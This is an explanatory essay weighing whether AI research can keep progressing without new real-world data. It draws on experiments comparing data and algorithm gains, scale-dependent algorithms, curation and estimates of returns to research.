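# Whether AI research can keep progressing without new real-world data

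## What is real-world data, and what does AI research use it for?

In AI research, real-world data means records of what people wrote or did, or of what happened in the physical world. Examples include a Wikipedia article, a court judgment, an accountant's spreadsheet and the camera feed from a moving car. Synthetic data, by contrast, comes from an AI model or a simulator. Human-generated data is the part of real-world data that exists only because a person wrote, demonstrated or judged something, such as a novel. A weather station's log is real-world data but is not human-generated.

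AI research needs data because chatbots learn from examples instead of having their answers programmed by hand. Developers write a learning algorithm, a procedure for turning data into a trained model, and run it on an enormous collection of examples. The other major input is compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. Companies can get more compute by building data centres, but it is less obvious where they can get more data, because so much of it used to come free with the internet. In *A Stargate for Data*, Will DePue calls the web a one-time subsidy, consisting of decades of books, posts, images and papers that people put online without any thought of training AI.

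### How developers build a model

Most companies don't disclose how they build their language models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) gives an unusually full account of how the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence built six models, which the team released with most of the data, code and logs behind them.

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the compute. The model reads a stretch of text and predicts the next token (a short chunk of text, often only a few characters). The learning algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the right token more likely next time. Repeating this over trillions of tokens gives the model most of its knowledge and its general command of language. Researchers track progress with the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts data it has not seen.

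The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens at this stage. The sources are collections of text that people wrote: Wikipedia, StackExchange, old books, chat logs from Ubuntu's support channels, court opinions, European Parliament proceedings, patents, medical abstracts and several huge crawls of the open web. The team's pretraining material also includes about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, among them worked reasoning for 250 million maths problems. Much of the synthetic text still starts from human writing, such as web pages that models rephrased, translated or turned into questions and answers.

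Many developers now add mid-training, in which the model continues the same prediction exercise on a narrower range of material. The K2 Team used about 1.9 trillion tokens for this stage, with more long documents, reasoning, code and transcripts of AI agents at work. Other AI models produced most of those transcripts. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports a controlled comparison in which later training was identical. Mid-training on 280 billion tokens, a small amount of data next to a pretraining run, raised one model's score on DeepSWE, a software-engineering test, from 11.7 to 15.7.

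In reinforcement learning (RL), the model instead attempts tasks and earns a reward for good results, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Developers have to supply RL environments more than text. These are tasks with tools and an automatic score, in which the model practises. Verifiable tasks suit RL best because a program can check the result, as with a formal proof or code that comes with tests.

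Each coding environment in *K2-Horizon* starts with a pull request on GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, often with a discussion attached. Software restores the program to its state before the change. A language model then writes an instruction describing the change without revealing the solution, and an AI agent builds an isolated copy of the program and a script to test it. The team accepts the environment only if the script fails on the old code and passes once the original fix is applied. About 64,000 environments passed a further round of checks, and the team trained on the 38,000 it rated high quality. Machines did nearly all of this work, but the correct solutions and the judgement that the changes were worth making came mostly from programmers.

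Test scripts cannot score everything, so people evaluate some model responses. Anthropic's public notice on model training describes human reviewers who compare several responses to the same prompt and evaluate them for helpfulness, accuracy and safety. Developers also give the model examples of good answers to imitate, some written by people and some by stronger models.

### Where the data comes from

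The EU's AI Act has also forced some disclosure about the leading commercial models. It requires every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the summary's headings as public datasets, private datasets, scraped pages, user data and synthetic data.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) has an entry under each of them. The company used more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. It also used conversations from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex (subject to opt-outs), synthetic data from three earlier GPT models, and examples of office work it commissioned from experienced professionals. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, is similar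 for text and images. It also lists printed texts the company acquired and data from employees' use of unreleased models.

Neither company gives proportions, and the top bracket on the form, "more than 10 trillion tokens", has no upper limit. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, an outside assessment, criticizes Anthropic for describing its data only at a high level. So an outsider can't tell what fraction of a frontier model's training data came from people, though that fraction matters for almost everything that follows.

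The Commission designed its headings largely for copyright holders. Sorting data by what has to happen to produce it is more useful for working out what machines could gather by themselves.

| Kind of data | Who or what produces it | Can machines collect it unaided today? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing text, images and video | People, mostly for other purposes | Yes on the public web, where crawlers gather it. Private archives need contracts and printed books need scanning |
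| Expert demonstrations and judgements | Professionals and paid reviewers | Mostly no. Software can record the work, but a skilled person has to do it |
| Sensor and movement recordings | Cars, robots, cameras and the people who operate them | The recording, yes. The movement needs equipment out in the world, and often a human operator |
| Feedback from use | Users of AI products | Yes, once people use the product and allow it |
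| Results of physical experiments | Laboratories | In a few settings with robotic equipment |
| Machine-made data | AI models and simulators | Yes, at the price of compute |

Money helps less than one might expect in the expert row. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, a company that builds RL environments for AI developers, some of them for training models to resist malicious instructions. That work requires specialists in attacking AI systems, and McIntyre says in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire." Models can do part of the judging, but someone still has to know whether they judge well. The K2 Team, for example, had one language model score candidate coding tasks and another audit the test scripts.

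Automated physical experiments are further along than the table might suggest, at least in one area of biology. In February 2026, according to *The automation of scientific discovery is accelerating*, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced that GPT-5 had designed experiments in making proteins without living cells, which Ginkgo's robotic laboratory then carried out. The system tested 36,000 conditions over six rounds and brought the cost of a gram of protein 40% below the previous best. This produced new real-world data with very little human labour per measurement, but it required a building full of robots and reactions fast enough for six quick rounds. Robots can't speed up some other experiments. Transformer points out that an AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing.

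### Quantity, quality and coverage

"Running out of data" can mean at least three things. Tom Davidson separates them in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), crediting the breakdown to Herbie Bradley. The example of a learner driver can illustrate each.

A learner who has had three hours of good lessons but needs twenty is short of quantity. They need more of the same kind of lesson. For an AI developer, this would mean needing more encyclopedia articles, or more coding environments at the same level of difficulty as the ones it already has.

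Someone who learns to drive by spending many hours watching a careless uncle has a data quality problem, because the examples are on the right subject but show too little skill. Davidson's examples of higher-quality data for AI are expert step-by-step solutions to hard maths problems, and harder coding environments. Removing the worst data also counts as improving quality.

Data can also lack coverage, meaning that it contains nothing on a skill at all, just as months of practice in a dry country teach a learner driver nothing about ice. Davidson mentions the skill of operating factory machines. Building a financial model in Excel is a less obvious example, because a developer may have thousands of finished spreadsheets but no record of the steps an analyst took to make one.

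That last case matters because coverage gaps are easy to miss when there is a lot of text about a task. Writing about a task is different data from a record of someone doing it. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) uses the card game Dominion as an example. The web has plenty of strategy advice for the game, and Claude writes persuasively about it but isn't great at playing it. Code is the big exception, since the text of a program is the work itself rather than a description of it.

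The remedies differ too. Better sample efficiency lets a learner reach the same level of skill with less data. Filtering the data or using better experts can raise its quality. None of these helps much with a skill that appears nowhere in the data, and DePue makes the same point about information that exists only inside organisations or in people's heads. An able learner may still work out some unfamiliar skills from related ones, as drivers from dry countries eventually learn to slow down on ice. Much of the dispute is about how far AI can do this.

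### Better learning algorithms and competent models

"AI progress" can mean two things, and one can happen without the other. The first is research progress, which means finding a learning algorithm that gets more out of the same data or compute. The second is competence in a field, such as a trained model's ability to do a company's accounts.

Learning algorithms can transfer between very different fields, but trained models transfer poorly, and Forethought rests much of its case on this difference. The game-playing system AlphaZero has a learning algorithm that can master both chess and Go, but it has to train afresh for each game, because a network trained on chess is of little use at Go. Similarly, researchers developed the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to process text, and it turned out to work for images, audio and robot control as well. A Transformer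 trained only on text still cannot label a photograph.

The two achievements therefore have different data requirements. To do accounts, a model needs data it can learn accounting from. A researcher testing whether algorithm A beats algorithm B also needs a dataset, but it can be the same one used last week. It should be the same one, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the algorithm or the data made the difference.

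The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed pretraining loss as fast as possible, is a clear example of AI research progressing without new data. Almost the only constraint is that everyone uses the same training and validation data (Elie Bakouch, *the era of (auto) research*, 2026), so contributors didn't have to collect any. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 successive records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Developers later used one of the ideas, a method for adjusting parameters called Muon, to train large commercial models such as Kimi K2.

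A 31-fold gain in speed is not a 31-fold saving in data, though. Much of it came from faster code and better use of the chips. A separate track of the same contest fixes the model as well as the data and counts training steps, which is closer to asking how much the model learns from each batch of text. The company Prime Intellect set two AI agents loose on that track for two weeks, as it describes in Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). They made about 10,000 training runs and cut the human record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. That is 2%, mostly from tuning and recombining methods that people had published. When the company required genuinely new ideas, the agents failed to improve on the baseline. (This was in spring 2026, and the makers of both agents have released newer models since.)

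Small experiments can also mislead. To choose its pretraining mix, the K2 Team trained 33 small models on each of three candidate blends of the same sources. Among models with 1.5 billion parameters, the blend heavy in instruction-style examples scored best and the web-heavy one worst. When the team extrapolated the results to about 31 billion parameters, the order reversed, and the team based its choice on that extrapolation. *K2-Horizon* reports no full-size run of the losing blends, so the reversal remains a prediction, but it is a good reason not to assume that every finding from a small fixed dataset will hold for a large model.

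The two achievements overlap in one case. If AI systems are to do the research, they must be competent at AI research itself, a field with its own gaps in data coverage. Code is abundant, but records of how a good researcher decides which experiment to run next are much scarcer.

### The question, stated precisely

Suppose no new real-world data were collected after today, but computers kept generating synthetic data and running experiments. How much could human or AI researchers still improve learning algorithms? In which fields could models become competent without new records from people or physical equipment?

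Davidson thinks data shortages would slow AI research but not stop it, and that the resulting algorithms would need only modest amounts of new data in each field. Reed and DePue expect that AI won't be competent across most of the economy until people collect data that does not yet exist in usable form. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* questions whether even research can progress without new data, arguing that all four big breakthroughs in language models came from unlocking a new data source.

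## Has past progress come from new data or from new ideas?

Jack Morris's 2025 essay, reprinted by Freethink, pairs each of four AI breakthroughs with the data source it opened up. AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, used ImageNet, a large database of labelled pictures. The Transformer (2017) made it practical to train on the text of the web. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022, let models learn from people's judgements of which answers were good. Reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, learn from verifiers, which are programs that can check an answer, such as calculators and compilers.

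Morris argues that the ideas were mostly old. The training objective behind pretraining goes back to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s, and the relevant RL methods date from 1992. If nobody had invented the Transformer, researchers might have found some other network that could learn from the web. In Morris's best example, a group spent about a year adjusting a different design, called a state-space model, until it performed roughly as well as a Transformer trained on the same data. Morris infers that any method can learn only so much from a given dataset, so the next breakthrough has to come from new data. The essay suggests video or robots as sources.

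Two kinds of evidence count against the view that past progress came from new data. Some data sources sat unused for years until somebody had the right idea, and some new methods brought big gains on data that hadn't changed.

The web had been public for about 25 years when Google researchers published the Transformer. Until then, the usual design for language was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and keeps what it has read in a memory of fixed size. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, explains in *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026) why such networks could make little use of so much text. Reading in sequence is slow on chips built to do many calculations at once. The training signal also fades as it travels back through a long passage, so the network struggles to connect distant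 words. The Transformer removed both obstacles. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained both designs on the same data for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), and the Transformer reached the same loss with about an eighth of the compute, or much less in the larger runs.

Compilers existed decades before o1, so they alone don't explain why RL started to work when it did. Millidge wrote in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that it did so partly because pretrained models had become good enough to get some answers right, which gave the training something to reward. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks developers could probably have got interesting maths results from this kind of training on GPT-3, years earlier. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, an interview from August 2026, Greenblatt attributes the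 delay to bugs, settings that were hard to get right and limited compute.

The state-space example is also weaker than it looks, because a third method might still beat two that reach the same score. Millidge adds that state-space models, like LSTMs, have a memory of fixed size, so for long texts developers combine them with the Transformer's attention mechanism instead of replacing it.

Still, Morris is right that each breakthrough brought a new source into use at scale, but the fourth source counts as "data" only in a loose sense. Nobody has to go out and collect a compiler's results, so another breakthrough of that kind could happen without any new real-world data.

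### The age of datasets and algorithms

Alexander Wissner-Gross made a similar argument about ten years earlier in *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a reply to the website Edge's annual question for 2016. Wissner-Gross worked out how old the main algorithm and the main dataset were when each of six famous results was achieved.

| Result | Algorithm and its age | Dataset and its age |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model, 10 years | Spoken *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts, 3 years |
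| Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess, 1997 | NegaScout search, 14 years | 700,000 grandmaster games, 6 years |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical machine translation, 17 years | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news pages, same year |
| IBM's Watson wins *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts, 20 years | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia and other sites, 1 year |
| GoogLeNet nears human level at classifying objects, 2014 | Convolutional neural network, 25 years | ImageNet, 4 years |
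| DeepMind matches people at 29 Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning, 23 years | Arcade Learning Environment, 2 years |

In the AI advances that Wissner-Gross reviewed, the algorithms were on average about 18 years old and the datasets less than three. He suggests that good algorithms lie unused in old papers until a suitable dataset becomes available.

Part of that gap, though, comes from how Wissner-Gross counts the ages. Five of the six systems used a variant of an older algorithm, and the table gives the age of the original. GoogLeNet's own network, for example, was new in 2014 and so younger than ImageNet. By contrast, the table dates Watson's dataset from an update the year before, although two of its sources, Wikipedia and Project Gutenberg, are far older.

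The list also contains only successes. To know whether new datasets tend to bring breakthroughs, we would also have to count the datasets that didn't bring one. Compute was getting much cheaper throughout this period, so an old algorithm may have needed faster chips rather than a new dataset. Deep Blue, for example, ran on chips that IBM had built specially for chess.

DeepMind's Atari system produced its own training data by playing games in the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of more than fifty games that run in software, so the result doesn't fit easily with the view that progress needs real-world data. The Transformer, which came too late for the list, doesn't fit the pattern, because the original GPT appeared one year after the algorithm and decades after people started putting text on the web.

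### Training old recipes on new datasets

A better test would change either the data or the training recipe while holding the other fixed. Millidge's 2025 essay proposed training an old recipe and a new one, each on old data and on new data, with the same compute. Millidge expected the data to matter more. The open model Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as the older Llama 2 but performs far better, and Millidge attributes the difference almost entirely to bigger datasets that target the skills people test. As Millidge admitted, this argument is based on experience, and it has no detailed measurements to support it.

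Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, and Jerry Han, a college student, published a test of this kind on the Dwarkesh Podcast website in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one public dataset and one openly published model recipe (the network's design and training settings). The first recipe was GPT-2's and the last was OLMo-2's. The earliest dataset was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages linked in Reddit posts with enough upvotes. The latest was UltraFineWeb, which starts from crawls of the whole web and uses a trained classifier to pick the pages most likely to improve a model.

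They trained models from scratch on combinations of the two, with compute budgets of 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. For each combination, they looked for the best way to divide the budget between model size and amount of training text.

Patel and Han scored models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions. They couldn't use pretraining loss because it depends on the text being predicted, and the datasets differ. They expressed each improvement as a compute multiplier. A multiplier of 4 means the newer recipe or dataset reaches the older one's score with a quarter of the compute.

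At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data gave a multiplier of 12.0, or 1.51 a year compounded, while six years of better models gave 3.7, or 1.24 a year.

The two kinds of improvement were also mostly independent. Patel and Han trained all 49 pairings of recipe and dataset at a slightly smaller budget, then modeled each score as the sum of a fixed contribution from the recipe and another from the dataset. This model explained 88% of the variation in results, which means better data helped an old recipe about as much as a new one. The other 12% is a mixture of interaction and noise, which they can't separate because they trained each pairing only once.

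This independence holds for benchmark points but not fully for compute. If the two savings multiplied, the 2025 recipe on 2025 data would need about 44 times less compute than the 2019 recipe on 2019 data. The measured joint gain was 1.57 times a year, which compounds to only about 15 times over six years.

The 12.0 figure probably comes much more from better text than from a larger amount of it. By the usual rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ operations uses about 6 billion tokens. OpenWebText has 9 billion, so even the 2019 dataset was large enough for the biggest runs in the experiment.

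"Better" here means better for OLMES. The Pile is newer and broader than OpenWebText, but it did much worse. Its 22 sources include research papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents, and Patel and Han explain that little of this material helps with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. They expect coding or problem-solving benchmarks would have given very different numbers.

### Gains that grow with scale

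The models in the experiment were very small. Greenblatt puts GPT-3's training compute at about 3 × 10²³ operations, which is 30,000 times the experiment's largest budget. The models' size matters because of Millidge's argument in *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* that the main job of architecture research is to remove whatever stops models from getting bigger, and that lower loss at a fixed budget is often a side effect.

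One of Millidge's examples is QK norm. A Transformer's attention mechanism scores earlier tokens by how much they matter for the current token. In large models these scores can grow so extreme that training becomes unstable. QK norm rescales the numbers used to compute them. It barely changes a small model's loss, but Millidge calls it vital for stable training at scale, so an experiment on small models will show almost none of its benefit.

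Mixture-of-experts models are a more visible example of progress from new ideas. They use only some of their parameters for each token, which makes a huge model affordable to run. Millidge estimates that the largest have about 10 trillion parameters, compared with hundreds of billions for the largest models that use every parameter for every token. Patel and Han warn against concluding from their own numbers that model research mattered much less than data.

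Researchers call an improvement scale-dependent if it saves a larger share of compute in larger training runs. The LSTM-to-Transformer change is the best-measured example. Suppose that an older algorithm's loss, above the minimum that no model can get below, falls with compute C as a·C^(−α), while a newer algorithm's falls as b·C^(−β). Setting the two equal shows how many times less compute the newer one needs to match an older model trained with compute C:

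f(C) = k · C^(1 − α/β), where k is a constant.

The saving is the same at every scale if the exponents α and β are equal, but if β is larger, the saving grows with the size of the training run, even if nobody invents anything new.

Gundlach and colleagues found that LSTMs and Transformers have clearly different scaling exponents. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly easy loss target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They extrapolate that the saving would be 77 times at 2017 compute levels. The exponents were almost the same for an early Transformer and a modern one with several later improvements.

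They then estimated that better algorithms developed from 2012 to 2023 cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 3,360 at 2023's scale. Most of this came from two changes. The switch to an early style of Transformer accounts for a factor of 352. Another factor of 3.7 came from Chinchilla scaling, which followed from the discovery that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained on. All the other improvements they counted come to a factor of about 2.6. Because these factors multiply, it is natural to compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the two big changes make up 88% of the total. For a training run of only 10¹⁶ operations, progress over the same period might have cut the compute needed by a factor of just 20.

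The factor of 352 from one new architecture does not contradict Patel and Han's 3.7 for all model improvements, because the two experiments barely overlap. Patel and Han's design left out both of the big changes. They started from GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, and they found the best balance of model size and text for every recipe, which gave even the 2019 recipe the benefit of Chinchilla scaling. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on datasets.

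The 352 figure is somewhat doubtful too. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, points out that the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ operations, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates by about five orders of magnitude. LSTMs might also do better with more careful tuning. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, and the two big changes still made up most of the gains. However, they counted mixture-of-experts models as a flat factor of 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other estimates of these models' advantage, 7 at 10²² operations and 20 at 10²⁰, from studies in which the advantage grows with compute.

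Some data improvements, by contrast, seem to matter less in large models. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with five filtered versions of it. A model with 15 million parameters did better when trained on most of the filtered versions, however long the training. Models with 330 million parameters or more did better with the unfiltered sample once they had trained long enough. Large models even benefited from extra documents with the words in random order, perhaps because they could still learn which words tend to occur together.

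Developers still have reason to filter their data. The crossover took many passes over the same text, and the team estimates that for a full archive of 240 trillion tokens it might come at around 10³⁰ operations. Greenblatt estimates that Anthropic's Mythos model used a little over three orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3, so reaching that crossover would take more than a thousand times the compute used for Mythos.

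The 12.0 to 3.7 split would therefore probably be narrower at the frontier, and data might not be ahead at all, but nobody outside the large companies is in a good position to check. However, Ho observes that models kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute. This is evidence for data, because better data can explain the improvement and scale-dependent algorithms can't easily do so.

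### How much progress would remain without more compute?

If past gains came from a few ideas that helped more as training runs grew, the same amount of research with a fixed supply of chips would achieve less. The choice of baseline can also make progress look faster than it is. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models improves in efficiency by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs. The same series shows no improvement when measured against ordinary Transformers, if mixture-of-experts models are assumed, as in their paper, to be twice as efficient at every scale.

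Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the problem but thinks it is small for the figures AI companies probably use. (A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI software ever faster without matching growth in hardware.) Davidson guesses that companies compare each new model with a recent one, so compute doesn't have much time to grow in between.

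In an invented example, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the second model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ operations, so the new methods appear to be about 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of the extra compute, the company should train a model using the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ operations, then estimate how many operations the 2025 methods would need to match it. If they would need 2.5 × 10²⁵, the true efficiency gain at constant compute is a factor of 2.5.

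That is a modest correction, and the logic seems right for comparing models a year or less apart. But Davidson stresses that the numbers are made up, and the size of the correction depends on measurements that companies would have to publish. His argument also doesn't justify estimates that compare today's models with those of 2012.

An idea that helps only in large models may look useless in a small experiment, so researchers who are short of compute might never find out that it works.

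### Curation and collection

Even if data accounted for most past progress, Patel and Han's result doesn't show that progress would stop without new data, because "data progress" includes both collection and curation. Collection means obtaining records that nobody had before, for example by paying doctors to write out how they reach a diagnosis. Curation means making better use of existing records by extracting the text more cleanly, removing duplicates and choosing what to keep.

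Most of the datasets in the experiment are selections from the same Common Crawl, so Greenblatt prefers to call the move from OpenWebText to FineWeb, a filtered version of the crawl, an algorithmic improvement. Researchers can study it with some chips and no new data from experts. People write more on the web than they did in 2018, but Greenblatt thinks this mattered much less than better scraping and selection. The experiment can't confirm this directly. A cleaner test would apply 2025 filters to a 2019 crawl.

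Curation can remove most of a dataset. DCLM-Baseline, the strictest of the five filters that Mohri and colleagues tried, removes duplicates and then uses a classifier to score pages for quality. It kept 2.1% of the tokens in their sample. Researchers choose such filters largely by trial and error on small models, much as the K2 Team chose its data blend.

Greenblatt pointed out to Patel and Han that automated researchers could do this kind of work by running the trials. If so, the data improvements that drove pretraining might speed up once AI systems take over the research. This seems plausible, since each trial ends in a number and no person has to judge the result. But the trials can mislead. The ranking of the K2 Team's blends changed when extrapolated to a larger model, and Mohri and colleagues saw the best filters for small models fall behind others in larger ones. An automated researcher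 would need enough compute to test at several model sizes. It would also need a benchmark that measures the right thing, or it might discard computer code from the training data because code doesn't help with multiple-choice questions.

Curation also has a natural limit. Patel and Han describe curation as using up a finite stock of useful text, and how much remains is a separate question.

### What the experiment can't say about expert data

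Patel and Han tested only pretraining, and they note that many of the gains of the last two years came from RL. Developers have also spent heavily on collecting data for RL. Millidge estimated in 2025 that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply human-made training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from AI developers. Those developers were paying people with doctorates and medical degrees to write questions, answers and worked reasoning. Millidge saw this as a reason to expect slower progress, because a system that needs experts to cover every skill still lacks a general ability to learn.

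Patel similarly argued in the interview with Greenblatt that it would have been very difficult to make GPT-3.5 good at coding without human experts. Greenblatt replied that companies spend perhaps 10 or 20 times as much on compute as on data, and that RL environments improved mainly because developers learned which ones to build and had AI systems help build them. Patel answered that oil makes up only about 1.5% of GDP, yet the economy would halt without it.

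Patel is right that an input isn't dispensable just because it makes up a small share of spending. But that doesn't show that more expert data caused most of the improvement, because an input can be essential in some minimum amount while adding little beyond it. Patel and Greenblatt were also partly arguing about different things, since Greenblatt claimed only that removing the last couple of doublings of expert data wouldn't have made a huge difference.

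Greenblatt suggested an experiment that would help settle the question. One team would post-train a model using today's methods, web data and very few human experts, while another would use 2024 methods and many experts. Greenblatt expects the first model to do quite well, but also raised a complication. If an existing model such as Mythos builds the training pipeline, it isn't obvious that the resulting model can be more capable than Mythos.

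## How many research directions in deep learning are still unexplored?

Nobody has published a count of unexplored research directions in deep learning. The closest thing is Anthropic's catalogue of tasks, which sorts the company's own model research into 378 categories of work. But Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that the company released only overall totals, and even a full list of researchers' tasks wouldn't show which ideas they haven't tried.

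A raw count of research directions would tell us little, because it depends on an arbitrary choice of what to list as a separate technique. Suppose deep learning had 50 known techniques and every new idea combined three of them. There would be 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 possible combinations. Listing two versions of each technique separately would raise that to 161,700, even though no one had thought of anything new.

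The number of combinations worth having and the compute needed to find them matter more. Testing all 19,600 triples on small models is feasible. At 10¹⁹ operations each, the largest compute budget in Patel and Han's experiment, the tests would take about 2 × 10²³ operations in total, less than Greenblatt's estimate for training GPT-3 once. Testing every triple at GPT-3's size would take about 6 × 10²⁷ operations, a little under 20 times Greenblatt's estimate for Mythos.

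Small tests are also sometimes wrong. If only 20 of the triples are worth having and 1% of the rest pass a small test by mistake, there would be 196 false positives, about ten for every useful triple. Retesting on bigger models would eliminate most of them, but it would still miss an idea like QK norm that had already failed the small test.

Ideas also differ greatly in importance, as Gundlach and colleagues found, but a count of unexplored directions would give the next Transformer the same weight as a slightly better normalisation method.

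### Returns to research

If good ideas are running out, each improvement should take more work than the last. Economists measure this with the returns to research, usually written r, which is the number of times software doubles in quality each time the total research effort put into it doubles. Quality usually means efficiency, so software that needs half the compute for the same result is twice as good.

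Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains r with an invented example. An AI system writes one research paper a month, and its first two papers make the software efficient enough to run two copies on the same chips. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months. If the one after that takes 18, the four copies need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the number of copies keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two copies finish in a month and a half, and later doublings are even faster.

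In general, if each doubling takes q times as many papers as the one before, then in the long run

r = ln 2 / ln q.

If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, r is about 0.63, and if it takes 1.5 times as many, r is about 1.7. At the dividing line, r = 1, each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, so twice as many researchers can finish it in the same time.

Small differences in r have large effects once AI systems do all the research. With an r of 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider an r of about 1.4, with which each doubling takes 24% less time than the last. Without other bottlenecks, progress would then be ten times faster after about a year and a half.

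Researchers estimate r for real software by dividing the software's rate of improvement by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli pools four estimates and concludes that the compute needed for a given task falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year, or 0.92 on a natural-log scale. Staff numbers at the leading AI companies have grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year, or 0.86 on the same scale. The resulting estimate of r is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

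In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) measured research effort by counting papers. Tadepalli lists Ege Erdil and colleagues' estimate for chess programs.

| Software | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models (efficiency of training) | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
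| Language models (mainly efficiency of running them) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Tadepalli |
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Erdil and colleagues, cited by Tadepalli |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 | none given | Forethought |
| AI software overall, with hardware growing | none given | 1 to 4 | Forethought |
| AI software overall, with hardware fixed | none given | 0.5 to 2 | Forethought |

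If these numbers are right, AI research has been getting harder about as fast as better software could make up for, or a bit more slowly. There is no sign of a sudden shortage of new ideas. But most of the ranges include 1, and Ho and Whitfill harshly criticize such estimates, including their own.

Research effort is hard to measure. Counting only papers about language misses ideas from other fields. The Transformer, for example, uses residual connections, which let information skip past layers of a network and owe a lot to work in computer vision. Counting only staff at AI companies leaves out academia. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has probably grown more slowly than company research, so including it would raise r.

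Progress is no easier to measure. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that software is rarely measured at frequent intervals. Estimates of how fast AI efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations of whether a software intelligence explosion would occur, and found that knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty.

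Compute was also growing quickly while researchers made these gains. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute makes up about two thirds of the research input and people the other third. If so, doubling the number of researchers while the chips stay fixed multiplies the input by only 2^(1/3), a 26% increase. The effective r is then a third of the measured one, so 1.89 becomes 0.63. Forethought reduces r by less, partly because better software also lets experiments use less compute. But it warns that researchers may have been picking the easiest ideas at each new scale of compute. Without new scales to explore, they would have to look for ideas at scales that others have already searched.

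These estimates also count a gain from a better dataset as a gain from research. In a world without new real-world data, r would be lower if that gain depended on newly collected data, but not necessarily if it came from filtering old web pages. Ho and Whitfill called for experiments to measure how much software progress is due to data, and Patel and Han's experiment is a first attempt.

Even an exact value of r would only measure how quickly ideas are getting harder to find, not how many remain. r must eventually fall to zero, because there is some limit to what software can do on a fixed set of chips. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* suggests that once AI systems can do all AI research, efficiency could improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching that limit. That range, from a million times to ten quadrillion times, is too wide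 to be of much use as an estimate.

One reason to expect that many research directions are still unexplored is that people learn with relatively little computation. Eth and Davidson expect the first AI systems that can automate AI research to use orders of magnitude more computation in training than a human brain performs while growing up. This is decent evidence that much more efficient learners are possible, but weaker evidence that anyone can find one by running experiments, since evolution had a very long time to work on the brain.

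### Could someone have invented the Transformer earlier?

The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented the Transformer two years before they did. Patel (2026) explains in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that many researchers had already seen the promise of attention. If the parts of such an important invention were available for two years before anyone combined them, other good combinations may be available now. Patel therefore sees AI research as full of easy discoveries for anyone with enough persistence and knowledge of neighbouring fields.

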